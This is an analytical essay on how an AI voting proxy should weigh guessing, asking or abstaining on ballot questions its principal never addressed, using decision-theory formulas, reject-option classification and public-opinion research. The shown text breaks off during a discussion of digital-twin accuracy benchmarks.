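# Whether an AI voting proxy should abstain, ask or infer when its principal has no stated view

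## Voting proxies and the questions their principals never addressed

An AI voting proxy is a computer system that votes on behalf of a person or an institution, its principal. It is modeled on the human proxies that shareholders have long appointed to vote their shares when they cannot attend a company's annual meeting. A human proxy votes as the shareholder's signed form directs or, where the form allows discretion, uses their own judgment. The AI version reads the motion, compares it with what it has learned about its principal, and submits a ballot. Recent versions use a large language model, a program that learns to read and write language from large amounts of text. Usually one organization, the operator, runs many proxies and sets the rules they share.

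A proxy can learn its principal's views from interviews, written instructions, past votes, or the principal's emails and posts. All of these sources leave some questions unanswered, because an interview covers only what the interviewer thought to ask and past votes cover only what has already come up. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) expect long interviews to give better predictions than short questionnaires, but they also expect a trade-off between how well the proxy represents its principal and how long the principal spends teaching it.

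Ballots are long. The Bloomberg columnist Levine (2026) writes in *The AI Will Vote the Shares* that the owner of a diversified portfolio gets hundreds of questions a year, from director elections to the occasional merger, and that almost none of them matter to the owner financially. Public ballots can be nearly as long. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, an essay by a political scientist, gives the example of California's November 2024 ballot, which had ten statewide propositions as well as contests for legislators, judges, school boards and water districts, and came with a 128-page official guide. Nobody briefs a proxy on all of these questions in advance. An unaddressed issue is a ballot question on which the principal has given the proxy no view and no instruction.

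Maria, an invented example used throughout, belongs to a housing cooperative of 1,001 members, each with one vote. She has told her proxy that she wants low rents and wants repairs done before things break. The members must now vote on whether to lease the roof to a telephone company for a mast, a subject she has never mentioned to her proxy. The income might hold rents down, but the installation might damage the roof. She may also have feelings about the mast's appearance or about radio waves that are unrelated to rents or repairs. Her stated views are relevant to the motion but don't settle how she would vote.

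### From the voting avatar to working agents

In *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, the computer scientist Umberto Grandi (2018) proposed "voting avatars", autonomous agents that would debate and vote for each citizen. He worried about low turnout and doubted that people would ever find the time for direct democracy on a large scale. When Madrid held an online vote on renovating a major square, only 8% of eligible residents took part. He illustrated the alternative in a short story about Sylvia, who receives a political agenda every morning and ignores it on most days because her avatar has already worked out a vote on each item. The avatar has trained for years on the votes she casts herself each month, her emails and social media, and the conversations they have whenever it gets something wrong.

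One of those conversations concerns extra visas for refugees from the Mars colonies. The avatar had suggested a vote against, based on some dubious sources that Sylvia had looked at out of curiosity a couple of days before. The story shows how a proxy that learns from personal data can misjudge its principal's view on a new issue, since reading a source is poor evidence of agreeing with it. Grandi did not think such avatars would be available soon. As a first step, he suggested decision aids similar to existing websites that match voters to parties.

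AI agents first cast real votes in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online bodies governed by the votes of people who hold a digital token, generally with more weight for those who hold more tokens. The best-documented case is Event Horizon, which ran a pool for small token holders in the Arbitrum DAO, using voting power the DAO had lent it. For six months the pool drew some 10 to 15 voters per proposal, compared with an estimate of a few thousand. Event Horizon then offered each user an agent. The user answered a few questions in under two minutes, and from then on the agent read each proposal and the forum debate around it, then voted. Within two weeks the number of voters rose from 10 to 150. Event Horizon's documentation, *Agentic governance*, mentions questions about preferences and risk tolerance, three ready-made archetypes to choose from, and a preview that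 lets the user step in before the vote.

Two minutes of questions cannot cover much of what a DAO votes on, so these agents must have regularly met issues their principals had not addressed, and they inferred their principals' views. Event Horizon argued that 10,000 agents voting with 90% accuracy would be better than ten people clicking buttons, but it assumed the 90% figure rather than measuring its own agents. The DAO's members were not persuaded and voted to cut the pool's borrowed voting power from 7 million tokens to 100,000. Several said one reason was that the DAO had never approved the move to AI (*[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*). In *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, Shreves counts more than 200 agents at the platform's peak and says the arrangement expired, but omits the earlier vote that had removed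 nearly all of the borrowed voting power.

Other DAO agents vote without a principal in the sense used here. Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* describes delegates that vote from a declared bias, one of them in favour of funding public goods. Token holders pick the bias they like, much as they would pick a party. *DAO-AI* (2025) tests an agent that forms its own position on each proposal, in simulation on more than 3,000 past proposals. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a personal agent that learns one holder's preferences, which is closer to Grandi's avatar.

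Most AI systems used in shareholder voting only give advice. JPMorgan's Proxy IQ recommends votes at American companies, according to Intelligize's *AI Takes on Proxy Advisors*, and Mondaq reports that the bank's own stewardship team makes the decisions with the help of such tools. Free Systems describes AI as voting for $7 trillion in assets, which seems to overstate its role. The same essayist built a personal delegate from a statement of his views on corporate governance, and it also only made a recommendation. It advised him to vote against a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems, and he agreed with its reasons. An official of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American investment advisers, took a similar position in January 2026, saying that advisers may use AI to help them decide votes but that systems able to carry out their own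 recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

iconik, a service that votes an investor's shares automatically, is an exception. Its founder explains in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *iconik beyond esg* that investors answer short adaptive surveys on environmental, social and governance topics, and that they need not answer all of them. FinTech Futures' *iconik Launches Innovative Proxy Voting Platform* presents this as a convenience, since investors can skip the issues that do not matter to them. This assumes that investors who skip an issue are indifferent to it, which may not be true.

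The proposal by Fulay and colleagues, which nobody has yet deployed, would go further than iconik. Fund managers now offer some investors a choice among ready-made voting policies, and in Vanguard's pilot only 2% of those eligible took it up. Fulay and colleagues would instead give every investor in a fund an AI representative. For investor *i*, with recorded preferences *x<sub>i</sub>*, and a proposal *p<sub>k</sub>*, the model estimates

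P(*y<sub>ik</sub>* = 1 | *x<sub>i</sub>*, *p<sub>k</sub>*),

the probability that the investor would approve. The fund weights each probability by the investor's share of the money, adds them up, and votes its shares in proportion or with the majority. Approval is 1 and disapproval is 0, and there is no third value for an investor who has no view. If the model is at a loss and returns 0.5, the sum splits that investor's weight evenly between the two sides. If the fund rounds each probability to a whole vote first, as the proposal also allows, the investor ends up on one side regardless.

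### Three kinds of silence

That missing value matters because a principal can be silent for different reasons. Maria may have a view that she never recorded. Perhaps she has complained for years about the mast on the next street, but never to her proxy. In that case, an inferred vote is a prediction of her view, and anyone could check it afterwards by asking her. Asking beforehand takes Maria a few seconds and almost certainly produces the right answer.

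Or she may have no view but would form one if she thought about it. She would settle on one side once she was told what the lease pays and what the installation involves. Inference is stranger here because the proxy has to predict the result of thinking that has not happened. Fulay and colleagues want AI representatives to estimate how investors would vote if they had the time and knowledge to study a proposal. They concede that doing so without imposing a single "correct" preference is an unsolved problem. One of their suggestions is to show the investor the reasoned result for approval, which amounts to asking. Maria might also vote differently today than she would after study, so it has to be clear which vote the proxy is trying to predict. A bare yes-or-no question will get only today's vote. To learn how she would vote after study, the proxy must give her the facts and some time, as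 Sylvia's avatar did when it talked with her about the refugees for five minutes. Sylvia found that the talk helped her build a solid view.

Finally, she may have no view and not care, even if someone explained the lease to her in full. No vote is then closer to her wishes than any other, so the proxy has no preference to infer, and asking her wastes her time. But if it casts an inferred vote anyway, that vote counts as much as the vote of the neighbour who will live under the mast.

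The classic evidence on how often people have no view comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 examined a survey that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse concluded that many respondents had no attitude to report and were making one up on the spot. Researchers call these nonattitudes. If respondents had been changing their minds instead, answers four years apart should have agreed less than answers two years apart, but they agreed about as well.

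He tested the idea with a deliberately extreme model, in which one group holds a stable view and everybody else answers at random. Anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must then belong to the random group, so their second and third answers should not correlate. Those who gave the same answer both times are a mixture of people with stable views and random answerers who happened to repeat themselves, and the model predicted a correlation of .47 for them. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the correlation was .004 for the switchers and .49 for the rest. The model fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds.

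Tom W. Smith's *Nonattitudes* (1981) reviewed the dispute that followed. People with no view often give one out of courtesy or to avoid looking ignorant. When interviewers offered "don't know" as an option, the share who chose it typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. On one question, which asked people to place themselves between liberal and conservative, it rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. In another study, between 14% and 47% of those who could not define a term in a question had an opinion on the question anyway. So if Maria's proxy asks "for or against the mast?", she may answer even if she has no view, and the proxy will have no way to tell, so the question should at least let her say that she has none.

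Converse's critics blamed the survey. Christopher Achen, reanalysing the same interviews, attributed the instability to vague questions, and John Pierce and Douglas Rose, in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974), argued that answers can vary around a stable attitude. If they are right, many people who seem to have no view are like the Maria who has a view but never recorded it, and the proxy needs a better question. Smith thought that both sides drew their lines too sharply and that people range along a continuum from no attitude to a firm one. On his reading, Converse's term apparently covers even someone who had no feeling about an issue before the interview but understands the question and answers sincerely on the spot. He was unsure whether it also covers people who already had some feeling about the issue but only weak or confused thoughts. The term therefore covers both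 the Maria who would form a view and the Maria who would shrug, and Converse's data cannot separate them because nobody gave his respondents a week to think.

Members of a housing cooperative may have fewer nonattitudes than respondents to a national survey. In the studies that Smith summarises, answers are steadier on concrete questions close to everyday life, and a mast on one's own roof is closer than foreign aid. Nonattitudes are probably more common when a DAO votes on adjusting a technical parameter, or when a shareholder faces dozens of director elections in one spring.

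### Four responses

Maria's proxy has four options on the mast motion. It can infer, casting the vote it predicts she would want without consulting her. It can ask her. It can abstain, either by recording an abstention or by submitting no ballot, which some voting rules treat differently. Or it can follow a default, a standing rule that applies whenever it has no instruction. The simplest is the status-quo default, under which the proxy votes against any change. Another is to vote with a company's board, as some shareholders choose to do through standing instructions.

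In practice, proxies combine these approaches. A proxy that asks still needs a fallback if Maria is on holiday and the vote closes on Friday. Sylvia's avatar infers everything, but she can interrupt, so her silence counts as consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis* describes an advisory tool that applies a written policy to most votes and leaves mainly the "last 10%" to people. Event Horizon proposed combining inference with abstention. Its agents would normally vote, but the whole pool would abstain if a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it. The rule would apply regardless of how much evidence each agent had of its principal's views. Even users who had given clear instructions on the proposal would lose their votes when those votes were most likely to change the result.

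## How to compare a guess, an abstention and a question

Whether Event Horizon's rule for close votes is a mistake depends on what a guess, an abstention and a question are each worth to the principal. The usual way to compare such options is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

### What one vote is worth

Suppose the right outcome on the mast is worth $500 more to Maria than the wrong one, counting the rent, the roof and whatever she feels about the view. This difference is the stakes, *s*. Her vote will probably not settle the matter, so the proxy also needs the pivot probability, *π*, which is the amount by which her vote, compared with abstaining, changes the probability that its side wins. It depends on how many people vote and how close the result is likely to be. Take it to be 0.01. A right vote then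 raises the chance of the outcome she wants by one percentage point, which is worth 1% of $500, or $5. A wrong vote lowers that chance by the same amount and costs her $5. An abstention leaves the chance where it was and scores zero. (Some voting rules upset this symmetry, for instance by treating an abstention as a vote against.)

The proxy does not know whether its vote will be right. Let *m* be its confidence, the probability that its best guess is the vote Maria would want. Inferring is then worth

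*πsm* − *πs*(1 − *m*) = *πs*(2*m* − 1).

With a confidence of 0.6, that comes to $5 × 0.2, or $1.00.

If the proxy asks, two more numbers come in. One is *q*, the chance that the vote is right once Maria has answered. It is below 1 because she may misread the question or answer in a hurry. The other is *c*, the cost of asking, which is mostly her time and attention, put into dollars. Asking is worth *πs*(2*q* − 1) − *c*. With *q* at 0.95 this is $4.50 minus the cost. Subtracting the value of inferring gives the condition for asking:

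2*πs*(*q* − *m*) > *c*.

The 2 is there because turning a wrong vote into a right one avoids a $5 loss and adds a $5 gain. For the mast, the left side is $3.50, so if the question costs Maria less than that, the proxy should ask it.

Decision theorists call the $3.50 the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, without subtracting the cost of learning it. The baseline is the best the proxy could do without asking, which here is a guess worth $1.00. An operator who compared asking with abstaining would value the question at $4.50 and interrupt people too often.

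The proxy can use the same calculation to choose between questions. Suppose a bare "for or against?" costs Maria 50 cents and gets her considered view 75% of the time, while a briefing on the lease costs her $3 of attention and gets it 95% of the time. Compared with a guess that has a 60% chance of being right, the bare question gains her $1.00 after costs and the briefing gains her 50 cents. If the stakes double to $1,000, the briefing gains her $4.00 and the bare question $2.50. If she has only an even chance of replying before the vote closes, and the proxy falls back on its guess when she doesn't, the information is worth half as much.

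If Maria would not care either way, *s* is zero. Under the formula, there is then no reason not to guess, because it includes only her interests and not her neighbour's.

### Why a weak guess is at least as good as abstaining

On a yes-or-no motion, the proxy's best guess is by definition at least as likely to be right as wrong, so *m* is never below 0.5 and *πs*(2*m* − 1) is never negative. If right and wrong votes weigh equally and the proxy's confidence is calibrated, abstaining is never better than guessing, and it is equally good only when the proxy has no information about how its principal would vote. For example, a guess with a 51% chance of being right is worth ten cents to Maria.

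Guesses that are more likely right than wrong help Maria on average, even though a 51% guess looks irresponsible. Suppose the proxy is 60% sure of its guess on each of a hundred motions like the mast. It would cast about 60 right votes and 40 wrong ones. The wrong votes would cancel 40 of the right ones, leaving a net of about 20 votes for what Maria wants. If it abstained on all hundred, the net would be zero.

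A status-quo default does worse than either if the evidence suggests the principal would want a change. If the proxy thinks there is a 60% chance that Maria would favour the lease, a standing rule to vote against it has a 40% chance of being right and an expected value of −$1.00.

Splitting a vote also gives up some of its value. If a fund splits each investor's weight, as Fulay and colleagues suggest, a 0.6 probability of approval leaves a net 0.2 in favour. For Maria, that would be worth 20 cents instead of the $1.00 from a whole guess, as if she had abstained with most of her vote. The reason to split anyway is to represent the group accurately. If a thousand investors all stand at 0.6, about 600 of them would approve. Splitting reproduces that division, whereas rounding each investor to a whole vote produces a false unanimous result. The best choice for each principal separately can therefore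 misrepresent the principals as a group.

### When a wrong vote counts for more

Equal weights are a choice, and abstention returns without them. Suppose Maria minds a wrong vote *λ* times as much as she values a right one. Inferring is now worth

*πs*[*m* − *λ*(1 − *m*)],

which is positive only when *m* is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*). With *λ* = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and the proxy's best guess always reaches it. With *λ* = 3 it is 0.75, and with *λ* = 9 it is 0.9. At 0.6 confidence and *λ* = 3, a guess on the mast would lose Maria $3.00 on average, so a proxy that could not reach her should abstain.

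The heavier weight also applies to the mistakes that remain after asking. For *λ* = 3, a vote cast after asking is worth $5 × (0.95 − 0.15), or $4.00, before subtracting the cost of the question. The table compares the two weights, with the other numbers for the mast unchanged.

| Confidence (*m*) | Value of inferring, *λ* = 1 | Most a question may cost, *λ* = 1 | Value of inferring, *λ* = 3 | Most a question may cost, *λ* = 3 |
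|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0.00 | $4.50 | −$5.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.60 | $1.00 | $3.50 | −$3.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.75 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $0.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.80 | $3.00 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 0.90 | $4.00 | $0.50 | $3.00 | $1.00 |

With *λ* = 3, a question is worth $4.00 at every confidence up to 0.75, because the proxy would otherwise abstain, and abstaining is always worth zero. Raising *λ* changes the value of a question most when the guess is fairly good. At a confidence of 0.75 or above, a question is worth twice what it was under equal weights.

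When a guess can have negative value, it helps to know which guesses are weak. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) compares relying on an AI system to crossing a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The spans average 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long ones and so experiences an average of 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate only 6 metres should refuse to cross if they can't see the pylons. If they can see them, they can use the short spans and skip the rest, which makes the bridge worth having. In Gans's model, declining to use the system has zero value, like Maria's abstention, and a bad enough answer has negative value. A proxy that has only one accuracy figure for all motions, like the 90% that Event Horizon assumed, cannot identify the motions on which it should not guess.

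Researchers who study such selective systems track coverage and risk. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the fraction of cases on which the system makes a prediction, and risk as the average loss on those cases. Suppose Maria's proxy is 90% sure on 60 motions and 60% sure on another 40. If it votes on everything, it gets 78 right and 22 wrong. If it votes only on the 60, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong, and its accuracy rises from 78% to 90%. But if right and wrong votes count equally, Maria is worse off, with a net 48 right votes instead of 56. If a wrong vote counts three times as much as a right one (*λ* = 3), she is better off, because the selective proxy scores 36 instead of 12. An operator that advertises the accuracy of the votes its proxies cast can therefore improve that figure by having them abstain more, whether or not this helps the people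 they represent.

### Chow's reject option

The threshold comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a system that may decline to classify a case. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate the rule using one penalty for a wrong classification and another for a rejection. The system should classify when the expected loss from its best guess is below the penalty for rejecting, and reject when the expected loss is above it. If the two are equal, it can do either. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection. The system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. Probabilities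 of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to yes, so the system doesn't need to distinguish them.

We can put Maria's abstention on Chow's scale by scoring a right vote 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong vote −*λ*. An abstention scores 1 less than a right vote, and a wrong vote scores 1 + *λ* less, so the penalty for abstaining is 1/(1 + *λ*) of the penalty for an error. With *λ* = 3 that is a quarter, and Chow's threshold is 1 − 0.25, the same 0.75 as before. With *λ* = 1, as in equal-weight voting, it is half. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), recent work has mostly assumed a penalty for abstaining strictly between zero and one half. This makes sense because at one half a coin toss does as well as abstaining, so abstaining has no advantage over guessing in equal-weight voting.

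Rejection does less harm in their applications partly because somebody else can take over. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes models in fields such as medical diagnostics that leave doubtful cases to a human expert, which is more like asking Maria than abstaining. Chow's rule also covers asking. Under equal weights, the cost of asking, as a share of the cost of an error, is (1 − *q*) + *c*/(2*πs*). The first term is the chance that her answer still leads to a wrong vote, and the second is the cost of the question as a share of the cost of an error. If a question costs her $1, the sum is 0.05 + 0.10, and the proxy should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.85. This threshold changes from motion to motion because *π* and *s* do, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this with a form of Chow's rule in which every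 case has its own rejection cost.

Maria may be unable to say what her time is worth or what *λ* is. Franc and colleagues consider two ways around this. She can cap the error rate on the votes the proxy casts alone and let it cast as many as the cap allows, or she can fix the share of motions on which it must vote and let it minimise the errors. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a cut-off on expected loss, with some randomising for cases that fall exactly on it. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* explains that a cap on abstentions is the natural choice when nobody can quantify the loss from a rejection but whoever handles the rejected cases can handle only a limited number. Maria could likewise limit the proxy to five questions a year. If each question took her about the same time, the proxy would ask about the five motions with the largest 2*πs*(*q*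 − *m*).

This comparison assumes that *m* is accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the true probabilities exactly, which never happens in practice. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two problems, which they call ambiguity and novelty. The mast is ambiguous for Maria's proxy because her stated wishes may conflict, and a good model will report low confidence. It is also novel, since she has never mentioned anything like it. Many models learn only how inputs relate to answers, not which inputs are familiar, so they cannot detect novelty. Such a proxy could report 90% confidence in its guess about the mast because leases usually lower rents, even though it has no evidence of what she thinks of masts.

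### Whether a wrong vote should count for more than a missing one

Considering only the lease, right and wrong votes should have equal weight. A wrong vote leaves Maria $10 worse off than a right one and an abstention leaves her $5 worse off, and equal weights already reflect that difference.

The case for a higher *λ* rests on harms unrelated to the vote's result. If the cooperative publishes how its members voted, neighbours who fought the mast may find Maria's name among its supporters, which would be harder for her to explain than a missing vote. She may also stop trusting the proxy. Hendrickx and colleagues list greater trust as a benefit of a model that declines to guess.

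These harms are just as large when the vote is unlikely to decide anything, so a fixed penalty *k* for each wrong vote describes them better than multiplying *πs* by a constant *λ*. Adding the penalty has the same effect as setting *λ* to 1 + *k*/(*πs*). If the embarrassment of a wrong vote under her name is as bad for Maria as losing $5, *λ* is 2 for the mast and the proxy needs to be 67% sure. In an electorate so large that *π* is 0.0001, the influence of her vote is worth five cents, so *λ* is 101 and the proxy needs to be 99% sure. That threshold seems right to anyone who thinks a proxy should not risk its principal's name for so little influence.

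But being on record on the right side may also be worth something. If Maria would be as pleased to find a right vote under her name as annoyed to find a wrong one, the two amounts cancel and *λ* goes back to 1. The argument for abstaining therefore also has to claim that being misrepresented does more harm than being represented correctly does good. Many people would probably agree when the vote is public and on a subject they argue about with their neighbours. The claim is harder to justify for a secret ballot on the colour of the stairwell.

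A high *λ* also makes some members lose more votes than others. Proxies tend to know least about members who have no time for long interviews, so they would abstain most often for those members, who have the most to gain from a proxy. One solution is to let each principal choose *λ*. Maria could say at the start how sure her proxy must be before it votes without consulting her, and an answer of 75% would set *λ* at 3.

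Abstention can also be better for reasons unrelated to *λ*. Maria might prefer to leave the decision to members who understand roofs and leases better than she does. Many proxies built on the same model may make the same mistake, so their errors would not cancel. And Maria may never have authorized her proxy to guess. Event Horizon's rule needs a reason of this kind, because under the basic formula a higher chance of deciding the vote raises the value of guessing and asking while the value of abstaining stays at zero. On that formula, a close vote is a reason to consult the users, if there is time.

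### Buterin's rule

Vitalik Buterin gave a simpler rule in a post on X on 21 February 2026, under which a personal agent should cast its user's votes on its own, but ask the user when it is unsure how they would vote and the issue is important. One press report, *Personal AI Could Replace Delegates In Crypto Governance, Says Ethereum Co-Founder*, changed the rule to require only one of these conditions, describing an agent that refers "only high-importance or ambiguous proposals" to its user.

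The formula supports Buterin's wording over the "or" version. The value of a question is a product, 2*πs*(*q* − *m*), so it is small if either the stakes or the proxy's doubt is small. With the other numbers unchanged from the mast example, a question is worth less than five cents on a $5 matter where the proxy is 50% confident, and ten cents on a $500 matter where it is 94% confident. An agent following the "or" version would ask in both cases.

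Requiring both uncertainty and importance, each with its own cut-off, still isn't the same as multiplying them. Suppose an agent asks only when its confidence is below 70% and the motion involves more than $1,000. It will ask about a $1,100 motion at 65% confidence, where the answer is worth $6.60, but not about a $10,000 motion at 75%, where the answer is worth $40. Buterin's post stated a principle and set no cut-offs, so a sensible implementation could relax one condition as the other grows more extreme.

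The rule uses confidence and stakes, *m* and *s*, but leaves out the pivot probability, *π*. If a DAO decision is worth $5,000 to a small token holder whose tokens have one chance in 100,000 of affecting it, a question is worth less than five cents, even if the agent has no idea how the holder would vote. On a committee of five, a question can be worth asking even about a matter few people would call important. If one vote shifts the odds by 30 percentage points, a $50 matter at 60% confidence justifies a question costing up to $10.50. Buterin may have meant an important vote rather than an important issue, in which case the rule would take *π* into account. He might also reply that if every agent reasoned from its own tiny *π*, none would ask its user, and the DAO would decide its largest questions by inference. That is a fair objection to applying the formula one user at a time when thousands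 of agents follow the same policy.

The rule also doesn't account for the attention that questions take from the user, even though saving attention is the reason for the proposal. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reported in January that Buterin saw decision fatigue as a problem that new DAO designs should address, partly with AI. In the February post, he argued that attention limits decentralised decision-making more than participation does. But the rule doesn't limit how many questions an agent may ask. If a DAO puts up 2,000 proposals and one in twenty is both important and uncertain, the user gets a hundred questions.

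The missing terms have to go somewhere, and they end up in the word "important". Rearranging the formula, an agent should ask when

*s* > *c* / [2*π*(*q* − *m*)].

If Maria's proxy is 60% confident and a question costs $3.50, the proxy should ask if the issue is worth more than $500 to her. If a question costs $1, the threshold is about $143. If her vote is ten times less likely to decide the result, both thresholds are ten times as high.

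## Predicting a vote from a person's other views

The comparison of guessing, asking and abstaining was based on an assumed 60% confidence in the proxy's guess about the mast. Maria has never mentioned masts, so that confidence has to come from her other views. How accurate the guess can be depends on how closely those views are related to her view on the mast, and on how much of that relationship a language model can detect.

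### From a record to a vote

A proxy predicts its principal's vote from a record of that person. The least detailed record lists only demographic facts such as age, education and party. Stated positions add opinions on particular issues, and an interview adds the reasons for them. The record may also include past votes, which are the same kind of decision the proxy must make.

Most systems put this record into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, followed by the motion and an instruction to answer as this person would. The model itself is the same for every principal. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of people and the choices they made. Fine-tuning teaches the model about a population of voters, so the prompt still has to describe the individual. Either way, the model writes an answer and ordinary software turns it into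 a vote. The system can also request a probability, though it may not be reliable.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, study digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as one particular person. A twin makes the same kind of prediction as a voting proxy. In their account, the prediction starts from a prior, the answer the model would give with no information about the person, and the person's record then shifts it. For the mast, the prior reflects what the model has learned about leases, landlords and telephone masts. Maria's wish for low rents shifts the prediction towards yes, and her concern about repairs shifts it towards no. The size of each shift depends on patterns in other people's views, for example how often those who want low rents also welcome this sort of income. Maria's own opinion of masts does not affect the prediction.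 If she dislikes how they look, and nothing in her record tends to go with that dislike, the model can predict her vote correctly only by luck.

### How much one view reveals about another

Political scientists have measured how far people's views hang together. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, reanalysed a survey that put 13 policy questions to Americans in January 2014 and again in late February. Of the 1,137 people who answered the first time, 513 answered both times. The model treats the answer of person *i* to question *j* on occasion *t* as a sum of three parts:

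*y<sub>ijt</sub>* = *b<sub>j</sub>θ<sub>i</sub>* + *n<sub>ij</sub>* + *e<sub>ijt</sub>*.

Here *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the person's position on a single ideological line, and *b<sub>j</sub>* is how strongly the issue follows that line. Their product is the part of the answer that the person's other views predict. *n<sub>ij</sub>* is idiosyncrasy, the part that the person holds steadily but that doesn't follow from their other views. *e<sub>ijt</sub>* is instability, the part that changes between interviews. By assumption, the three parts are independent, so their variances add up to the total variance.

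Averaged over the issues, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation, idiosyncrasy for 42% and instability for 45% (the figures are rounded). For a proxy, the 14% is the part it could infer from a left-right position. Suppose it had located Maria exactly on the ideological line and knew nothing else about her. With normally distributed opinions and a motion that splits people evenly, the chance that its prediction matches her answer is

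½ + arcsin(*r*)/180°,

where *r* is the correlation between prediction and answer. Here *r* is √0.14, or 0.37, and the chance is 62%. That is close to the 60% assumed for the mast.

Several things could raise the figure. When Lauderdale and colleagues reduced the answers to three options (move policy one way, keep it, or move it the other way), ideology's share rose to 20%, because people were more consistent about the direction of change than about its extent. A yes-or-no vote resembles that version, and 20% implies a match of 65%. Adding a second ideological dimension raised the share from 14% to 24% without changing instability, so a fuller description of a person's ideology can predict some of what looks idiosyncratic. A proxy may also have facts that no policy survey collects, such as Maria's complaints about the mast on the next street.

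Inference may, however, work less well on obscure issues. The survey covered prominent national ones, and Lauderdale and colleagues expect that on obscure ones ideology and idiosyncrasy would both explain less of the variation and instability would explain more. People who knew little about politics were also harder to predict, with ideology explaining 12% of the variation among them, compared with 23% among people who knew a lot. People who follow politics professionally may overestimate what inference can do, because ideology predicts politicians' views better than citizens' views. On the issues put to both groups, it explained 55% of the variation among state legislators and 15% among citizens.

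Whether a proxy should guess or ask depends partly on whether people's views on the issue are idiosyncratic or unstable. Americans had steady views on immigration and marijuana, but their position on the ideological line barely predicted those views. On such issues a proxy will guess badly but can get a dependable answer by asking. Answers about unions were neither steady nor ideological, so a proxy would guess badly and might also get a different answer if it asked again two months later. The mast is probably like marijuana, because views on it have little to do with left and right, but people tend to have settled opinions about their own roof.

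Researchers disagree about how much of public opinion is idiosyncratic. In *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, the same three researchers (Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty, 2025) used British panel data and again found many people with meaningful opinions in combinations that no ideology would predict. Freeze and Montgomery (2015) argue in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* that researchers have overstated both the instability and the incoherence of public opinion. If Freeze and Montgomery are right, a proxy has a better basis for inferring a person's missing views from their other views.

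### Brazilian proposals and the party line

The most direct test on political choices comes from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Visitors to a website called Brazucracia saw pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro and picked the one they preferred. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, analysed 8,719 of these choices, made by 267 participants among 67 proposals. The work first appeared in 2024 as a paper with Grandi and Hidalgo. Hidalgo had introduced "augmented democracy", in which software agents help citizens take part in more decisions, in 2018.

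Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants and tested them on the other half. Each prompt described the participant by characteristics such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. Each pair of proposals appeared in both orders, because language models tend to favour options based on their position in the text. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, and three others came close to 70%. BERT, an older and much smaller model, predicted 50.8%, about the same as random guessing.

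The benchmark was a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing ones Bolsonaro's. Gudiño-Rosero compared it with each of the six models for four combinations of voter and candidate, and the models did better in 21 of the 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two proposals from the same programme, which the bundle rule cannot predict.

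This shows that party lines fail to predict many choices, but it is weaker evidence that the models captured individual voters' preferences. The models were trained on how half the participants chose among these same 67 proposals. If most people preferred clean energy to another proposal, a model could predict clean energy for everybody and be right most of the time. The bundle rule ignores popularity, so a model can beat it without distinguishing one left-wing voter from another. A harder benchmark would predict, for every participant, whatever most of the training half chose.

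### Dividing by people's own consistency

People don't always answer the same question the same way, so even a perfect copy of someone would miss some of their answers. Researchers therefore often report normalised accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own earlier answers. If Maria repeated 80% of her answers two weeks later and the model matched 64% of her original answers, its normalised accuracy would be 64/80, or 80%.

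Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, the largest public dataset for this purpose. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over several weeks, covering personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. They then made a "twin" of each person by putting most of that person's answers in a model's prompt, and had the twin predict the rest, which came from 16 classic experiments on judgement and a study of what people would buy at various prices. For yes-or-no questions, accuracy is the share of the twin's answers that match the person's. For scales, it is 1 minus the gap between the two answers divided by the range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person said 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

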